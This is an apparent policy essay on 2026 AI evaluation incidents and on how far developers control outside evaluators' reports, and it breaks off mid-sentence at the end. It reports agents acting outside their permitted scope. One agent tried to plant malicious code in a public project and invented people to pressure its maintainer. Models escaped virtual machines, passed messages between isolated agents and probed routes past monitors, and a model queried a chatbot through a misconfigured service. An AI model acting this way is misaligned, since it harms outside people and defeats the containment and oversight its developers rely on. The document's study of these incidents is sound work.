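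The institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

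The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring, and the evaluation had no monitor of its own. The institute now requires a reason each time it grants internet access, is adding live monitoring, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to solve without going out of bounds.

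The open connection also let one agent leave public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start.

### OpenAI's offline world and its stop system

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, but another failure followed on 20 September. An internal model was trying to identify the author of a blog post in a training environment with no internet access. When its search tool found nothing useful, it used a misconfigured network service to question a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person soon began a review. The run should then have stopped automatically, and the 30-minute rule had been public for almost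 a month, but the run continued until staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying there was confusion about whether to stop it.

OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. Its models now train without live internet access, in what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages, where they can still practise searching and using applications. OpenAI had its most cyber-capable models attack copies of its environments. The models escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between isolated agents. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue these attacks.

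OpenAI's "offline" setup kept some outside connections for measurements, logging and logins. The company says that the attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access, and that it has since patched the weaknesses (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Physically disconnecting the data centres would go further, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

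*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop system that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a person ends the job, Control Room refuses all its later requests. The stop doesn't depend on the researchers' own code, which changes often, and if Control Room fails, every request is refused.

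The system can take up to 35 seconds to halt a run after the decision to stop, because it briefly stores recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. In September, making that decision took longer than the halt. If an alert came after 15 minutes, ruling out a false alarm took the full half-hour and the halt took 35 seconds, a run would continue for about 46 minutes after the model first misbehaved. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the intrusion took days, but perhaps not for a model that needs to send only one message.

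### What a closed environment leaves out

OpenAI says the internet isn't necessary for training or "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Some of the evaluations that do need it are important for safety. A model can read pages in a saved copy of the web, but nobody there can answer its messages. UK AISI's agent invented people to put pressure on a maintainer, which it could do only because the maintainer was real. If the connection had been closed, nobody would have been at risk, but the institute would probably not have learned that the model would do this without prompting.

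Testers can try to build the missing parts. Anthropic recreated the main features of its Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, using a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had wrongly written the same thing there, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure outside the simulation.

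Cyber ranges include convincing details so that testers can learn about real attacks, but a model that meets many convincing fakes has more reason to mistake a real company for another fake. The prompts in Irregular's exercises had also told Claude it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a list is an easy precaution, but it changes the test a little, because an attacker who uses the model won't provide one.

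The right test environment depends on whether testers are measuring ability or conduct. To find out whether a model can break into a network, they can remove its safeguards and keep the test offline. To learn how it behaves in use, they need to test it as customers or staff would use it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. A test without those safeguards would greatly overstate this tendency in the versions customers use, though it would be a fair guide to how the models behaved in OpenAI's internal evaluations at the time.

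Better containment also doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no permitted solution. Agents in Anthropic's four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours, so a shorter exercise might have ended before the problems began.

### The December 2026 cyber test

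The UK institute's next major result came from a closed environment and shows how the set-up can distort a measurement even when nothing escapes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest range, the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The designers had not planted a route in. An agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems, working alone and without internet access.

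GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

But the institute had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. They still had no login credentials. The institute calls this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test starts as if an intruder were already inside the network. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could have broken through the edge of the network, which is the first line of defence for many companies.

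More runs wouldn't have fixed this. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78%, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. That figure applies only to this range and starting position. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided Sol had the same head start.

Other features made the exercise easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, and the software lacked recent patches. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. In some ways the exercise was harder than a real attack, since real networks contain forgotten old systems and careless users. The institute also thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

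Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the test to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. That seems a fair use of the test. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute will strengthen the range's isolation and test starting positions outside and inside the network.

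### Who should host the test

The incidents happened in environments run by a developer, a commercial evaluator and a government institute, so none of these types of host is inherently safe, though they have different strengths.

| Host | Safety | Realism | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can read the model's reasoning and cut off its output, but an escape may reach the company's own systems | Can use its real internal tools | Weakest; the developer builds the test and sees the questions |
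| Commercial evaluator | Keeps the test away from the developer's systems, but one mistake can affect several developers | More varied scenarios than one company could build | Stronger on test design; often depends on developers for work |
| Government institute | Has its own security staff and can call on national cyber experts; still made errors | Can choose conditions that a developer might avoid | Strongest, though it usually needs the developer's permission to use the model |

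Tests can endanger the developer's own systems. Before OpenAI's alert led to action on 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. That is a reason to run dangerous tests on separate machines, which an outside host provides. But the developer then depends on engineering that it can't easily check. Anthropic learned from its own logs, months late, that a partner's network was open.

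The government institute has a slightly better record of discovery, having taken three days. This is weak evidence, since its agent happened to send data through an anonymity network, the sort of traffic security staff look for. The institute was slower to tell the developers. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the institute stopped the runs. It has since begun reviewing how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop.

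Some review of this kind is justified, but it gives the developer another reason to refuse a test. Evaluators will find it hard to contest a refusal when the stated reason is public safety. Shared written standards for isolation would help, because an evaluator that met them could ask the developer to explain a refusal.

The safest arrangement for dangerous tests is probably to divide the work. The evaluator or institute would build the targets, keep the questions and do the scoring. The developer would run the model and keep the power to cut off its output. Both would check every network path before the first run. The evaluator would lose some secrecy, because a monitor on the developer's side has to read the model's text during the test. The developer could keep only the alerts and delete the rest, but then it couldn't later search old runs for a missed incident, as Anthropic did, so the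 evaluator would have to keep the logs. SC Media's commentary suggests that contracts should cover this, so that a customer can find out months later whether its tests ran on a faulty configuration.

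## Does the developer's control change what evaluators report?

An evaluator that keeps its own logs may still need the developer's agreement to publish what is in them. The developer has usually chosen the evaluator, agreed on the subject and supplied the evidence. The findings can still be true, and evaluators have reputations to protect. The agreements of autumn 2026 show fairly clearly what powers two leading developers have over a report. It is harder to show that these powers have changed a report, because nobody sees what the same team would have written independently.

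### Who gets to edit the report

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies had privately wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. According to one of the two people, the talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

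Both companies objected to this description. Anthropic said it was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source agreed that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

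The difference between letting a developer approve a report and letting it only redact confidential information matters less when that information is also the evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitor misses a third of its agents' harmful actions because it reads only summaries of long sessions. The company could fairly call both the figure and the reason security secrets, since an attacker could use them. The evaluator could still write that the monitoring "has significant gaps", but readers couldn't tell whether the problem was modest or serious. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps do lead to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, said evaluators know that they give something up in return for access, whether or not anyone says so.

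### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published its terms. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's, and METR's team of six is the only member so far.

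METR's terms with Anthropic give it much more freedom than OpenAI's sample contract, which requires assessors to get written approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories" (in translation). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but must withhold customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models.

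Anthropic withholds the model designs because the same evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the six evaluators apart from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing.

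METR's right to criticise redactions is useful because it makes bad redactions embarrassing for the developer. In a review published in March, METR (2026) compared the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version, judged the cuts against four criteria and found most of them reasonable. Readers learn much more from such a review than from the redactions alone. However, METR can only criticise a redaction, not reverse it.

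The approval rule in the lowest tier is harder to defend. Anthropic wants new evaluators to learn how its models work before they publish freely. This is a fair concern, since newcomers may well misread results. But a right to comment on drafts would let Anthropic correct mistakes, while a right of approval also lets it block an accurate report. Anthropic has also said that it will consider widening SecureBio's access after SecureBio finishes its current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to soften its findings, though nothing suggests that it will.

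### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that anyone reading their reasoning could detect it. Transluce will check how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

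METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two agree on the scope.

Goodfire, which builds tools for interpreting what happens inside models, will analyse training runs and help debug them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for this work. The arrangement looks more like consultancy than assessment, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns and its help may well make OpenAI's models safer. thezvi cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion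 and that Goodfire turned it down.

The public terms for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI are vague, so the table compares the three agreements that are known in more detail.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
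| Which employees can they talk to? | Employees may share as with a colleague | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI selects |
| Who sets the scope? | METR controls its methods and criteria | Agreed claims, models and periods | Agreed subject; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What is off limits? | Customer data, legally privileged material, most details of model design | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Models and tests outside those OpenAI has selected |
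| Who pays? | METR takes no fees | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks |
| Who controls publication? | METR; Anthropic can redact within set categories | Apollo; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence | Transluce; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What if they disagree? | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

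OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo or make redactions merely because the material could make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This important limit helps if Apollo can recognise a breach. It usually can with a redaction, since it has read the passage. But if OpenAI refuses to hand over a dataset on the ground of intellectual property, Apollo may never learn what was in it.

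### What employees say and what internal models do

Apollo may not publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team twice changed the training data after a model wrote about deceiving its graders. To publish this, Apollo would have to find the changes in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that weakened its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

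A rule against printing unconfirmed remarks is reasonable, because people misremember and may know only their own part of a project. Journalists and accident investigators look for a second source for the same reasons, but that source doesn't normally have to be the organisation under investigation. The rule does more harm where records are poor, especially when the only evidence of a problem is that several people noticed it.

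Transluce's team will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The Hugging Face break-in came from models in internal testing, and if Transluce found a similar tendency in an unreleased model, it couldn't tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press OpenAI to act, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had reason to.

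Transluce has tried to limit the effect of OpenAI's control by promising to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it does, readers will at least know how much OpenAI restricted the evaluation.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Critics immediately said that the November agreements fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Von Arx added that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI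 before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

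OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

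OpenAI's defence is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't show that the company has kept the promise. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the promise, though OpenAI can still meet it later. The company and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot, but they haven't settled the details.

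The assessors' contracts don't explain the shortfall in access, because nothing about the subject requires it. A company worried about leaks could let an evaluator read Slack on a company laptop, and Anthropic already lets METR use its internal tools. OpenAI may have other worries. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, citing about 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to be careful about who reads its employees' messages, but evaluators may also learn the most from those messages.

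### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during METR's own investigation.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired give different reasons for the firings. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the true reason was his warnings that researchers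 were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang said the message to those who remained was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an internal investigation had confirmed the violations. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it has not published the details. The former employees call the stated reasons a pretext.

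Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence, and companies often have legal reasons not to publish evidence about individuals. The effect on evaluators depends less on who is right than on how the remaining employees respond. They know that OpenAI removed people whose job included talking to evaluators, and that the dispute concerned what those people had shared. If they are unsure where the line is, the safe course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. A list of approved employees could help, because those on it would know they have permission to talk. It would help more if OpenAI published the rules they must follow.

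Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR about six weeks later, though for a narrower assessment than METR had wanted.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation Korbak worked on is the best public record of how an outside team and a developer negotiate over a report. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face hack. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement left out whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked.

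*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a visit to OpenAI that was planned to last two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work, asked for more, and received roughly 200 others along with a full copy of the agents' message board, which came late on the last day. Their first draft said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

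OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. The transcripts still included only runs that matched OpenAI's search terms for signs of intrusion. To check what was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. It found only three of those agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a much larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August.

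The team ended up with six days instead of two, and saw most of the evidence only on the last visit. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming a result that showed its own data were incomplete, giving the team much higher rate limits, and making nine researchers available for questions. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems itself. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, the public would probably have read an honest report that concluded very little.

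Control over the text had smaller effects. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 extracts from the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. The team says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

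METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their substantive claims. The footnote shows that the developer's control can shape a report even when the developer demands nothing, and the team deserves credit for disclosing this. Readers can't tell from it how much changed. The effect might be as small as a gentler adjective or as serious as leaving out a suspicion that the team couldn't quite prove.

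The team also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for people. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if its analysis was deceptive. They spot-checked its work, but the transcripts and the analysis were often hard to interpret. An evaluator could avoid relying on a model it is investigating by using another company's model, if the developer would let that model read its transcripts.

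### Redacted evidence and unwelcome findings

Anthropic made the heaviest redactions in a recent report. In its November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress, METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration and found none. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

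In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. McCandlish argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR describes.

The roadmap argument is a good one, and it would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. But competition also gives the company a reason to redact, so readers can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. METR knows what the passages contain, and a government body with the right clearance could check the underlying analysis without publishing it. This work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it, so it doesn't test the narrower redaction categories that the company announced in October.

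A review by METR is also evidence against the suspicion that evaluators hold back. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the number of people surveyed and to the wording and lack of detail in the questions, and said the results were little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance of AI substantially speeding up research at an earlier stage.

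Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator, so the criticism didn't end the relationship. But METR is unusually hard to replace, because few groups have its experience and its opinion carries weight with the public. A less famous nonprofit that published the same criticism might not be invited back, and the company wouldn't have to explain why.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

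Nobody has run an experiment on AI evaluators, but economists have run one on auditors of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, conducted with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system.

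Factories had previously chosen their own auditors. The trial instead assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

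The Gujarat trial introduced random assignment, a central fund and the threat of a second measurement all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Its auditors also differ from AI evaluators in ways that make the AI case look better. METR and Transluce take no fee, publish under their own names, have a mission beyond winning the next contract, and would lose a great deal if caught hiding a result. It would be unfair to expect them to produce false reports at anything like the Gujarat rate.

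The similarity is that in all the autumn agreements the developer picked the evaluator and can decline to pick it again. Refusing money weakens one of the incentives that the trial removed, but an evaluator still needs models to evaluate, and only the developers have them. Access can therefore influence an evaluator as a fee would, and to a small nonprofit it may be worth more.

AI evaluations also lack the repeat measurements used in Gujarat, where an auditor who misreported a reading knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. If a second team rechecked one finding in five at random, an evaluator who softened five findings would face a 67% chance of a recheck on at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer could allow this by giving two organisations the same access and asking the second to repeat part of the first one's work. OpenAI has instead given its four assessors different subjects,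 which widens coverage but makes them unlikely to notice each other's mistakes.

### Testing many versions and showing one

Developers can also influence a result by trying many versions of a model and submitting the one that does best. This happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private variants there and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The Arena entry Meta advertised at the launch was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download.

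The gain from this doesn't require any variant to be better than the others. Each score is the variant's true quality plus some luck, and the highest score tends to belong to a lucky variant. If n equally good variants each take a test with standard error σ, the best score exceeds the true one on average by m(n) × σ, where

m(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of the area under it below z. The integral gives the average value of the highest of n random draws, which is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. As a rough check on the result for ten, a single variant has an 84% chance of scoring less than one standard error above its true quality. The chance that all ten do is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so the best of ten will usually score more than one standard error too high.

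On the Arena, a model with 3,000 votes against similar opponents has a standard error of about six rating points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 13 points too high. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study and pointed out that a model keeps collecting new votes after its release. If the model gets another 9,000 votes and the final score pools all 12,000, the excess shrinks to about three points, because the first 3,000 votes make up only a quarter of the total.

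Variants usually differ in quality, so a developer that picks the one with the highest score is partly picking a better model. If the true differences between variants are as large as the standard error, the top scorer among ten variants scores about 2.2 standard errors above the average variant, and about half of that gap is luck.

In safety testing, the developer would want a low score. Suppose a company has ten checkpoints that each deceive users in 5% of cases, and it runs 400 test scenarios on each. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten results will be about 3.3% on average. If the company gives an outside evaluator that checkpoint and its result, the reported rate will understate the true rate by about a third on average, even though the company ran the test correctly and reported the result accurately.

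An evaluator that runs new scenarios on the same checkpoint will get about 5% on average, since luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. A reviewer who only checks the developer's method and arithmetic will find nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to repeat tests with their own private questions. They could also ask in every agreement how many versions the developer tested before it chose the one it handed over, which would take the developer almost no effort to answer.

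## What can outsiders conclude from a restricted evaluation?

An evaluator that learns how many versions the developer tried can allow for that in its results, but its readers usually can't, because they never see the model, the data or the passages the developer removed. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing their incidents, but wrote that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI's security alert. But connecting the intrusion to a test required OpenAI's own records.

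### Two short reports

Suppose two small teams each get three days with the same model through an ordinary API. The first team writes:

"We asked the model 20 times for a program that steals saved passwords, presenting the request as a school exercise. It wrote a working program 14 times. The developer has our prompt, and we will publish it in 90 days."

The second team writes:

"We sent the model 400 requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused them all. We found no evidence that it would assist an attacker."

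The first team's finding doesn't depend on how much access it had, because three days were enough and anyone can try the prompt once it is public. The second team's finding is limited by what the team couldn't do. By the rule of three, 400 refusals rule out only compliance rates above about 0.75%, and only for requests like the ones the team sent. The team may not have tried any jailbreaks, and a filter may have stopped requests that the model itself would have answered.

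A little probability shows how much the difference matters. Let q be the chance a reader gives, before seeing the report, that the model has a certain flaw. Let d be the chance that the team would find the flaw if it were there. If the team never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, then after a clean report the reader should put the chance at

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain flaw, a clean report from a team with a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it exists lowers that estimate to about 4%. If the team had only a 20% chance of finding it, the estimate falls to about 26%, so the reader learns very little. If either team finds the flaw, the reader can be sure it exists, however unlikely the team was to find it.

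Evaluators also raise false alarms. The UK team that searched for sandbagging models flagged three that were not sandbagging, and a broken tool can make a model appear to fail. A reported flaw is therefore convincing only if readers can see the evidence or repeat the test. If the first team had written that the model "showed a willingness to help attackers", and the developer had redacted the prompt and the number of attempts, readers would have to trust the team almost as much as if it had reported no flaws.

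Evaluators rarely know d, the probability that their tests will detect a fault that is present. They could estimate it by having someone plant similar faults in copies of the model and counting how many the tests find, though real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

A clean report is even weaker evidence when the developer can suppress other reports. Suppose a developer hires three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw if the model has it, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A flawed model will get at least one clean report 87.5% of the time. A reader who knew about this arrangement and initially put the chance of a flaw at 30% would lower it only to about 27%, compared with about 18% after a clean result from a single test that would have been published either way. Readers therefore need to know how many outside evaluations took place as well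 as what the published one found.

### What the evaluator has to disclose

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions to ask: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. Our second team has the same problem, because it claims that the model wouldn't assist an attacker but tested only whether the model refused 400 requests.

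The model tested may also differ from the model released. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that companies submit a checkpoint to an outside auditor at least a week before release. The checkpoint should be extremely similar to the released model, but this is difficult to check. Until the match can be proved with hardware, a report should at least identify the checkpoint, list which filters were on, and include the developer's statement of what it changed afterwards. The rest of the set-up also affects the results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testing moves from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents.

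Readers also need to know what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. If the second team had requested a version without filters and the developer had refused, the finding would apply to the product but wouldn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. If the team had never asked, readers might doubt its methods more than the developer's openness. Readers can't tell these two cases apart unless the report lists the requests.

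Knowing who paid an evaluator is not enough to judge its financial independence. METR takes no fees, but it uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for testing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to depend directly on the companies they assess. It would help if reports stated what share of the evaluator's budget and computing power comes from the developer, since an evaluator would worry much less about losing 2% of its computing power than about losing half.

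### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to standardise some of these disclosures through AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum that includes a checklist. The Forum cites early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, but says far more work is needed to make embedded evaluators effective.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the 19-page document looking for loopholes. These are its conditions on control and conflicts of interest, with the gaps Bak-Coleman found:

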